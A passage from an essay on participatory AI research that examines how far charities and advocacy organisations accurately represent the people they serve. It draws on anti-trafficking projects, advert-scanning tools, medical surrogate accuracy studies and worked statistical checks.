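Gautam and Tatar give the most detailed account of dependence. They spent five years working with an anti-trafficking organisation in Nepal and with survivors of sex trafficking who lived in its shelter homes. The project was about participatory design in computing, not AI, but an AI project would face much the same difficulties.

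Survivors of trafficking in Nepal typically come from poor families and can't read, and many families shun them when they return. Those in the shelter homes relied on the organisation while they worked towards what they called "dignified reintegration", which included earning their own money, being accepted and being able to deal with institutions.

The organisation treated survivors mainly as people who lacked things. Gautam and Tatar trace this partly to money. Anti-trafficking groups in Nepal get little funding from the government and compete for grants from a few international donors, who respond to proposals that emphasise survivors' needs and deficiencies. Staff came to believe in these deficiencies, and to some extent so did the survivors. As passive recipients of help, survivors had little voice in the shelter home, and their self-confidence suffered.

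This affects what a researcher hears. If someone has learned to describe herself by what she lacks, a question about her needs will probably produce a list of deficits that matches the organisation's grant proposals. The match looks like confirmation, but both accounts may come from the same source. (Gautam and Tatar don't test this, since they didn't compare what survivors said inside and outside the shelter.)

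The researchers wanted survivors to have more control over the organisation's work, but decided not to confront the organisation because it could have ended the researchers' access to the survivors. More seriously, it gave survivors real support. If the researchers had mishandled a conflict, survivors could have lost that support, and the researchers had little or nothing to offer in its place.

They changed their approach instead. They stopped concentrating on what survivors lacked and asked what knowledge, skills and resources they already had, which Gautam and Tatar call an assets-based approach. They hoped that working examples would persuade the organisation to give survivors more say. The work took three forms:

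- They presented the organisation and the survivors as dependent on each other, since the organisation also needed the survivors.
- They took up the organisation's own ambitions for technology.
- They used its need for donors' money as an opening for survivors to help design projects.

Both the organisation and the survivors took part, though not equally, as Gautam and Tatar acknowledge.

The researchers had to keep the organisation's trust, and they supported it by maintaining its website and raising money for a shelter home early in the COVID-19 pandemic. This was decent and probably necessary, but it made them less independent of the organisation whose practices they hoped to change. The paper is their own reflection, so a reader can't easily tell how survivors would have judged the compromise. A short AI project would have less time to earn trust and even less to offer people if it disrupted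 the arrangement they relied on.

### Safeguards, in the order a project needs them

A team can't remove the host's influence but can reduce it and show readers how much remains. Four safeguards address most of the problem. They are separate from the host's pay and decision rights, which the team should already have agreed.

**Projects should use several recruitment routes.** A project that recruits only through an advice charity can't tell whether the views it hears are shared by applicants in general or only by the charity's clients. Adding a second charity helps a little, but adding a route that involves no charity helps more. The projects that Kim and colleagues examined used posters, radio, social media, bus stops and loudspeaker announcements. The team should record which route each person came through. Public advertising tends to attract confident people with free time, so it works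 best as an addition to a trusted host. FINDHR had hosts in seven countries, several with support from other associations. This gave it variety across Europe, but applicants in any one country didn't necessarily have a way to join without going through the host.

**Consent should be separate from services.** The charity can pass on an invitation, but people should reply to the researchers, who explain the study and ask for consent. Ideally, the charity never learns who refused. The invitation should state that refusing, or leaving halfway, won't affect anyone's housing, advice or place on a waiting list. Researchers should pay participants directly and avoid holding a session just before an appointment where staff decide on someone's support. In a shelter with ten residents, everybody will know who went, but the team can at least offer individual interviews elsewhere, or a visit that residents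 can attend without answering questions.

Researchers should hold sessions without the host's staff, because people may not want to criticise a charity, or admit to having lied on a CV, in front of their adviser. This is harder when researchers chose the host for its knowledge and its clients' trust. In FINDHR the hosts shared responsibility for running, documenting and analysing the sessions, so their staff were probably often present. Some people also need support to take part, as the Greek job seekers pointed out. A participant could choose a support worker to wait in the next room, and the team could hire an interpreter from outside the charity. Researchers should also remove identifying details from notes before showing them to the host, because an adviser may recognise a client from a single sentence.

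**Record who was not reached.** Kim and colleagues found that researchers tended to publish the recruitment methods that had worked, and they recommend documenting refusals and unanswered invitations too. An invented record for the hiring tool might look like this:

| Route | Invited | No answer | Declined | Took part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice charity | 40 | 14 | 8 | 18 |
| Migrants' association | 30 | 19 | 6 | 5 |
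| Poster at a job centre | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 7 |

The record shows that 18 of the project's 30 participants (60%) came through one charity. The charity's clients were far more likely to accept the invitation (18 of 40) than people invited by the migrants' association (5 of 30). The association's members may have distrusted the university, or the invitation may have been only in English.

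The team should also ask the charity how it chose 40 people out of 600 clients and record the answer, for example that staff left out anyone who needed an interpreter. The record should name missing groups, such as applicants without email. Some details may be too sensitive to publish, especially if a group is small or at risk. Mushkani's atlas accepts requests to redact a record or restrict who can see it. A team can usually still publish the totals.

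## When organisations and affected people disagree, and how to find out

A research team can use a record of who took part, and by which route, to see whose views it has, but not to check whether an organisation's account of affected people is correct. That is hardest to judge when organisations contradict each other, as they do about software that searches sex-work adverts for victims of trafficking.

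### Software that scans adverts

Sex workers often advertise online, and so do traffickers, who use force, fraud or coercion to make others sell sex. Scanning software copies adverts in bulk and looks for signs that someone else controls the person advertised, such as the same phone number on many adverts.

Governments, companies and charities have all backed the idea. *Policing sex work online* (Brown, 2024) reports that Google gave three anti-trafficking organisations $3 million in 2013 to develop such models, and that more than 50 organisations, universities and companies have since said they are building similar ones. The US Department of Defense funded Memex, a programme that indexes adverts and forums. Thorn, a US non-profit that fights child exploitation, owns Spotlight, and police in Europe and the Americas use another tool, Traffic Jam, according to The Fuller Project's *AI is transforming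 the fight against trafficking*.

Moyo, Albayaydh and colleagues (2025), in *A Responsible Research and Innovation Approach*, cite figures crediting Spotlight with helping to identify more than 17,000 children and Traffic Jam with saving over 70,000 hours of investigation in 2020. Traffic Jam's developers say police can use it to build cases in months instead of years. If the first figure is right, Spotlight has mattered a great deal to some exploited children. But hours saved measure police work, and none of these figures shows how many people the tools wrongly flagged.

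To find victims, the tools also have to collect adverts from people who haven't been trafficked. The Fuller Project cites Forbes reporting that Spotlight gathered sex workers' adverts, often without their knowledge, and that police used the data to watch women from afar but didn't step in when they were in danger. Human Rights Watch, in *Using AI to Fight Trafficking Is Dangerous* (2024), objects that lists of warning signs often include ordinary safety habits, such as meeting a client in public first. Some of the models in Brown's list treat words like "new", "sweet" or "student" as suspicious. Sex workers who learn this may censor their adverts, and even a false alarm that leads to no arrest can bring police attention they have good reason to fear.

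A fairly accurate scanner would still produce many false alarms. Suppose 500 of 10,000 adverts involve trafficking, and the scanner flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It flags 450 adverts correctly and 950 wrongly, so only 32% of the flagged adverts involve trafficking. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real share. A police officer might be glad of a list in which about a third of the leads are good, but the people in the 950 wrongly flagged adverts might not be.

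### Two groups of affected people

Trafficking victims and independent sex workers are both affected here, and different organisations represent them. Two British publications from February 2026 show how differently these organisations can interpret the same adverts.

The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Behind the Profile* (2026) used automated indicators of possible exploitation to assess 62,900 adverts from 12 websites. Of these, 59% had three or more indicators and only about 8% had none. The research also included interviews with 12 women who had been exploited through such websites. Specialist support organisations helped to recruit them. The Commissioner, a public official who monitors the UK's response to modern slavery, wants the websites to be legally required to notify the authorities when they find indicators, and wants the government to consult on banning the sites.

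National Ugly Mugs (NUM), a charity that sends sex workers warnings about dangerous clients, responded in *Why online advertising matters for sex worker safety* (2026). According to NUM, one person may have several adverts because she tours, uses pseudonyms for safety or wants the website's algorithm to show her more often. NUM also argues that adverts let sex workers screen clients before meeting, and that a ban would push sex workers into more dangerous places.

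Neither account establishes how common trafficking is on these websites. An indicator isn't a confirmed case, and the experiences of 12 women who reached support organisations can't show what is typical. NUM says independent workers place most of the adverts, but its response gives no figure. NUM also has partnerships with some of the websites.

The two groups can have opposite views of the same website feature. Survivors told the Commissioner that exploiters had run their profiles and bookings, and the Commissioner wants websites to forbid third-party management unless they have verified that it is legitimate and safe. But some sex workers pay, or would like to pay, an assistant to handle messages. A rule that protects people from exploiters could also take this help away from sex workers who want it.

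The groups also overlap, and members of each disagree among themselves. Two of the 21 people Brown interviewed said they had been trafficked. Some of the Commissioner's 12 survivors wanted a ban and others wanted reform. Sabra Boyd, a trafficking survivor and writer quoted by The Fuller Project, objects that developers of anti-trafficking tools don't involve survivors. Some people may get little attention from either side, as Strolovitch found for the most disadvantaged constituents of US advocacy groups.

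A research team that picks one partner may therefore have picked the design as well:

| Partner | Problem the partner deals with | Tool that might result | Whose data the tool holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-trafficking group that works with police | Victims are hard to find | Advert scanner | Everyone who advertises |
| Survivor-led group | Courts depend heavily on victims' testimony | Private evidence store | Survivors who choose to use it |
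| Sex workers' safety charity | Clients can be violent | Checker for clients' phone numbers | Clients whom sex workers have reported |

The third tool exists, and lets NUM's members enter a phone number to see whether anybody has reported it. A paper could describe all three tools as "AI against exploitation, developed with civil society", but readers would learn very little from that description.

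### From detection to evidence that survivors control

A Canadian project changed its design after consulting survivor-led groups. In *Reframing AI-for-Good*, Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) describe their method, Radical Questioning, as a method for considering, before any design work starts, whether anyone should build an AI tool at all. The team included criminologists, lawyers, ethics specialists, survivors and AI researchers, some of whom had published detection software.

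The method has five steps:

1. **Define the problem.** The team began with "How can we detect trafficking in escort adverts?" and then asked who benefits from that definition. It noticed that the question assumes traffickers write the adverts, although some sex workers write or negotiate their own.
2. **Identify the people involved and their perspectives.** This included asking whose voice was missing and whose safety came first.
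3. **Understand the complications.** Survivors wanted different things. Some cared more about education or a residence permit than about prosecuting anyone.
4. **Map the ethical concerns.** For instance, a model learns from adverts that somebody has labelled as exploitation, but people disagree about what exploitation is. Words such as "petite", which some tools treat as a sign of child abuse, may single out Asian women.
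5. **Keep asking for feedback,** and check whether the team has acted on it.

The team consulted police, public safety officials, survivor-led groups, human rights organisations and legal scholars. When it approached the survivor-led groups, it asked how they would like to be involved and said it was willing to revise or stop the project. Building trust often took several conversations.

The team then gave up on detection. It had learned that prosecutions often fail for lack of evidence beyond the victim's testimony, which lawyers and judges may discount because of stigma or because trauma has made it inconsistent. It is now designing a tool that lets survivors record and store their own evidence and decide what to document and when. Survivors' comments also affected which information the tool displays, and led the team to postpone a decision on how to verify users.

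Consultation was a core step, since it changed what the team set out to build. It is less clear whether the new tool is what most survivors want. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that advocacy groups often relay affected people's views, partly because survivors are hard to reach directly. When the paper appeared, the team had planned but not yet done a structured survey of survivors and user studies of the tool. Some survivors might value the tool, but others might be afraid to keep such records on a phone that a trafficker could search.

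The team's choice of whom to put first also mattered, because police wanted detection and prosecution while survivor groups wanted autonomy and less harm. Nair and colleagues distinguish sex workers' advocacy groups from anti-trafficking organisations and describe their viewpoints as "radically different". Their list of those consulted doesn't name a sex workers' group, though one may be among the human rights organisations. Sex workers still benefit from the decision not to scan adverts. In another project, survivors' and sex workers' interests might conflict, and the outcome would then depend on the partner's view.

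### How well relatives predict patients' choices

The best evidence on how accurately one person can answer for another comes from medicine. When patients are too ill to decide about treatment, doctors often ask a *surrogate*, usually a close relative or someone the patient chose, what the patient would have wanted.

Researchers can test how well surrogates predict a patient's choices while the patient is still well enough to answer. As *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains, they describe a situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and ask the patient whether to use a breathing machine. Separately, they ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combines 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and finds that surrogates were right 68% of the time (95% interval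 63% to 72%). They did better on the patient's current health (79%) than on imagined dementia (58%), according to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

Surrogates in the 2006 review were no more accurate when patients had chosen them or when they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. But prior discussion may sometimes help, since the dementia review includes a 1994 study that linked it to higher accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Proxies' confidence may therefore grow faster than their accuracy, which is worrying for anyone who relies on them.

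A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. In a study of 200 pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so someone who knew nothing about them and always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with *kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

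kappa = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Patients and surrogates agreed in 96% of cases, and each said "yes" in 97.5%. By chance they would both say "yes" in 95.06% of cases (0.975²) and both say "no" in 0.06% (0.025²), so the expected agreement is about 95.1%. Kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, is then (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. Similarly, an organisation that correctly predicts that applicants want to be treated fairly has shown very little about how well it knows their views, because nearly all applicants want that.

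Relatives are an imperfect comparison for organisations. More than 90% of the situations in the 2006 review involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive, a very different decision from choosing software settings. A relative also knows the patient better than a caseworker knows each of many clients. Doctors may be more like caseworkers, but they misjudge patients too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a controlled trial that found substantial differences between what patients wanted and what clinicians thought they wanted.

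The most important difference is that a relative predicts one person's choice, whereas an organisation usually describes a group. Suppose 60 of 100 patients want a treatment, and their relatives are wrong about 16 of those 60 and 16 of the other 40. The relatives are right about 68 patients, as in the review, yet they predict that 60 want the treatment, the correct total, because their errors cancel out. If all the errors go the same way, as they might when an organisation campaigns on the subject, the prediction for the group will be badly wrong. The 68% figure is therefore not evidence that organisations describe groups accurately, or that they describe them inaccurately.

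The reasons for relatives' errors may carry over better to organisations. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put aside their own. Differences in how much risk each partner would accept also seemed to explain some mistakes. Staff at a charity might similarly dislike a risky feature that their clients would accept, or the reverse.

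### What is known about organisations

No published study seems to check civil-society staff's predictions about a technology against the answers of the people they speak for. One could exist outside AI research, where it would be easy to miss. Two studies of sex work come fairly close.

In *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach*, Bhalerao, McDonald and colleagues (2022) examined a platform that collects phone numbers from adverts so that organisations can send mass text messages offering help. They interviewed six of its developers, 17 people from organisations that do such outreach, and 24 people who worked or had worked in the sex industry. They recruited the last group both through organisations and on social media, with a different flyer for each.

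The accounts differed on matters of fact as well as opinion:

| Subject | Organisations' account | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for prayer | Recipients often asked for it | The platform's makers checked the messages and found very few requests, if any |
| Phone numbers that suddenly change | A trafficker may have taken the phone | Sex workers shared phones or used temporary numbers |
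| Religion | Several said they didn't push it | Almost all the sex workers preferred services without it |
| Repeated messages | They build trust | They can reveal to family or police that someone does sex work |

Only the first row compares the organisations' account with records, while the others compare it with interviews, in which people may also be mistaken. The organisations were mostly religious and all did outreach, so they can't represent civil society in general. The researchers had come to oppose arresting sex workers by the time they analysed the interviews, which may have influenced how they read the organisations' answers. Still, the phone numbers are a good example of staff observing something correctly but explaining it wrongly.

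Funding was one reason the disagreement continued. In follow-up discussions, organisations told the researchers that their websites had to oppose the sex industry because donors read them. Sex workers also read the websites to decide whether to trust a message. None of the three organisations in these discussions was willing to change its practice because of the findings.

The other study, *Technologies and Social Justice Outcomes in Sex Work Charities* (Strohmayer, Laing and Comber, 2017), found much closer agreement. It surveyed 50 sex workers and 28 staff of support projects about NUM's warning service, which had met the expectations of 87% of the sex workers and 95.7% of the staff. But each group rated its own experience, so the study didn't test whether staff could predict what sex workers would say. Strohmayer and colleagues also acknowledge that the survey largely missed people who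 had never joined NUM or had no use for the service, because most respondents were members.

### A procedure for checking

A team can learn whether an organisation's account is roughly right without a large study, but it needs to write the account down before it has affected people's answers. Otherwise, everyone involved may wrongly remember having expected those answers.

1. **Record the prediction.** Ask staff to put a number on it, with a range, and to name the people it covers and the reason for it. "Clients won't like this" can't fail a test, but "70% to 90% of our clients would refuse" can. Staff should answer separately before they discuss it, since their disagreements are informative. The team should also write down which result would change the design.
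2. **Question a small sample.** Use the wording the staff saw, and recruit by more than one route, with the safeguards already described for hosts and consent. The interviewers shouldn't mention the prediction.
3. **Compare the results,** allowing for chance. Break them down by recruitment route as well.
4. **Investigate the differences.** Show the staff the totals and ask what might explain them. Ask some participants for their reasons.

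A busy team will want to skip the fourth step. The organisation and the participants may give different answers because the organisation is mistaken, the sample is unusual, or the two groups understood the question differently. For example, if staff imagined a report to the immigration authorities and participants imagined a call for an ambulance, both may have answered correctly.

### An example with 40 people

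Suppose a team building an evidence store like the Canadian one considers a feature that automatically reports to the police when an entry suggests that someone is in danger. A survivor-led organisation predicts that 80% of survivors would refuse automatic reporting. The team then asks 40 survivors, of whom 22 (55%) would refuse it and 18 would accept it.

With only 40 people, the result could easily be several points off by chance. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a percentage, gives the range as

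(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample (0.55), n is the number of people (40) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 40% to 69%. The organisation's 80% is well outside it. If the true share were 80% and the sample were random, 22 or fewer refusals would happen only about once in 3,000 such samples.

The prediction therefore fails for this sample, but the test is rough. The same result would have been consistent with a prediction of 65%, and the team would need about 380 people for a margin of error of five percentage points.

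It also matters whether the error affects the design. A majority refuses whether the figure is 55% or 80%, so the team shouldn't switch automatic reporting on by default. But a team that had relied on the organisation alone might have dropped the feature instead of making it optional.

### If the sample is biased

The interval allows for chance but not for bias in who took part. People who distrust the police may also distrust researchers. Suppose the organisation is right that 80% of all survivors would refuse, but those who would accept are k times as likely to join the study. For every 80 people who refuse there are 20 who accept, so the share of refusals in the sample would be

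80 ÷ (80 + 20k)

This equals 55% when k is about 3.3. If survivors who accept police involvement were a little over three times as likely to take part as other survivors, the study would find 55% even though the organisation was right. That could plausibly happen if the team recruited through a victim support service that works with the police. Recruiting more people the same way wouldn't correct this bias, just as adding more cases doesn't correct the bias in a charity's files.

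The bias can also go the other way. If most participants came from an organisation whose clients distrust the police, the share of all survivors who would refuse may be even lower than 55%. Results by route can give a hint:

| Route | People asked | Refused | Share | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation's clients | 20 | 15 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| Social media and posters | 20 | 7 | 35% | 18% to 57% |
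| Total | 40 | 22 | 55% | 40% to 69% |

In this version, the organisation described its own clients quite well but wrongly applied that description to all survivors. The total of 55% depends mostly on how many people the team recruited by each route. With 30 clients and 10 others at the same rates, it would have been 65%. The team should report the results for each route separately and not treat the total as an estimate for all survivors.

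### When the organisation may still be right

An organisation can misjudge what people would choose but still be right about how that choice would affect them. Participants in a short interview may picture a police car arriving in time, while staff may have seen what happened to earlier clients after a report, such as a court case that lasted years or trouble over a visa.

One person's choice can also affect others. Sex workers often share phones, so a report from one phone could lead the police to several people who never agreed to it. Nair and colleagues write that Canadian police have used trafficking law against migrant sex workers and have labelled groups that support them as traffickers. The 18 people who accepted the feature couldn't consent for their flatmates, even if they all understood it perfectly.

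Surrogates in medicine sometimes put a patient's interests before the patient's wishes too. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 5 of 26 experienced surrogates said they wouldn't use software that predicts a patient's wishes, because they decided by what was best for the patient. To avoid confusing wishes with interests, a team can ask an organisation separately what people would choose and what the team should do. If people then choose something else, that counts against the organisation's prediction but not its advice.

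The second answer needs its own evidence. Otherwise an organisation could explain away any result by saying that people don't know what is good for them. Some outreach staff came close to this when they described sex workers to Bhalerao and colleagues as having "false autonomy". The team can ask the organisation for past cases, or for a prediction that someone could check. For example, if the organisation says that reports from shared phones will expose other people, a trial could test this with invented data before any survivor uses the feature.

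### What a paper should report

Readers need to know about a proxy to judge it. Moyo and colleagues set a useful example by stating that they didn't interview survivors, because they feared retraumatising them and had no welfare support to offer. They relied instead on people who had worked with victims. Their 13 participants were police officers, computer scientists, a criminologist and anti-trafficking experts. But the paper also says that the choice of participants ensured "all perspectives were considered", which is too strong because no one took part as a survivor or sex worker.

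A paper that uses proxies should report at least the following:

- which organisations took part, how many of their staff, and how the team found them
- whether the staff gave their own expertise, spoke for others or introduced participants
- which affected people the staff know, how recently they were in contact, and whom they rarely meet
- why the team didn't ask affected people directly, if it didn't
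- payments and other interests, including partnerships with companies that the research concerns
- which organisations with opposing views the team approached, and what they said
- what the organisation predicted, when it did so, and how the predictions compared with direct answers
- what changed in the design as a result, and which studies are finished and which are only planned

Most of this fits in half a page. If naming an organisation would put its clients at risk, the paper can describe the type of organisation instead, as Bhalerao and colleagues did.

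A reviewer can start with the sentences in which affected people are the subject, such as "survivors want" or "applicants prefer", and then look for those people in the methods section. If only staff answered, the claim has to change:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What staff interviews alone support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Survivors want to control their own evidence" | Answers from survivors found by several routes | "Staff at two survivor-led groups said their clients want this" |
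| "Most survivors would refuse automatic reporting" | A random sample, or a smaller study that states its limits | A prediction, labelled as one |
| "Survivors can use the tool safely" | Tests with survivors, with support available | Nothing beyond a list of risks to test |
| "Reporting could expose people who share a phone" | Past cases or a technical test | The claim itself, if staff can describe such cases |

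A reviewer who rejects a warning like the one in the last row because only a charity gave it may discard the most useful finding in the paper. A reviewer makes the opposite mistake by accepting the claim "co-designed with survivors" because a survivor-led group attended two meetings. The reviewer can ask how many survivors answered for themselves and what they were able to change. If none did, the authors can still publish what the organisation told them, attributed to the organisation.
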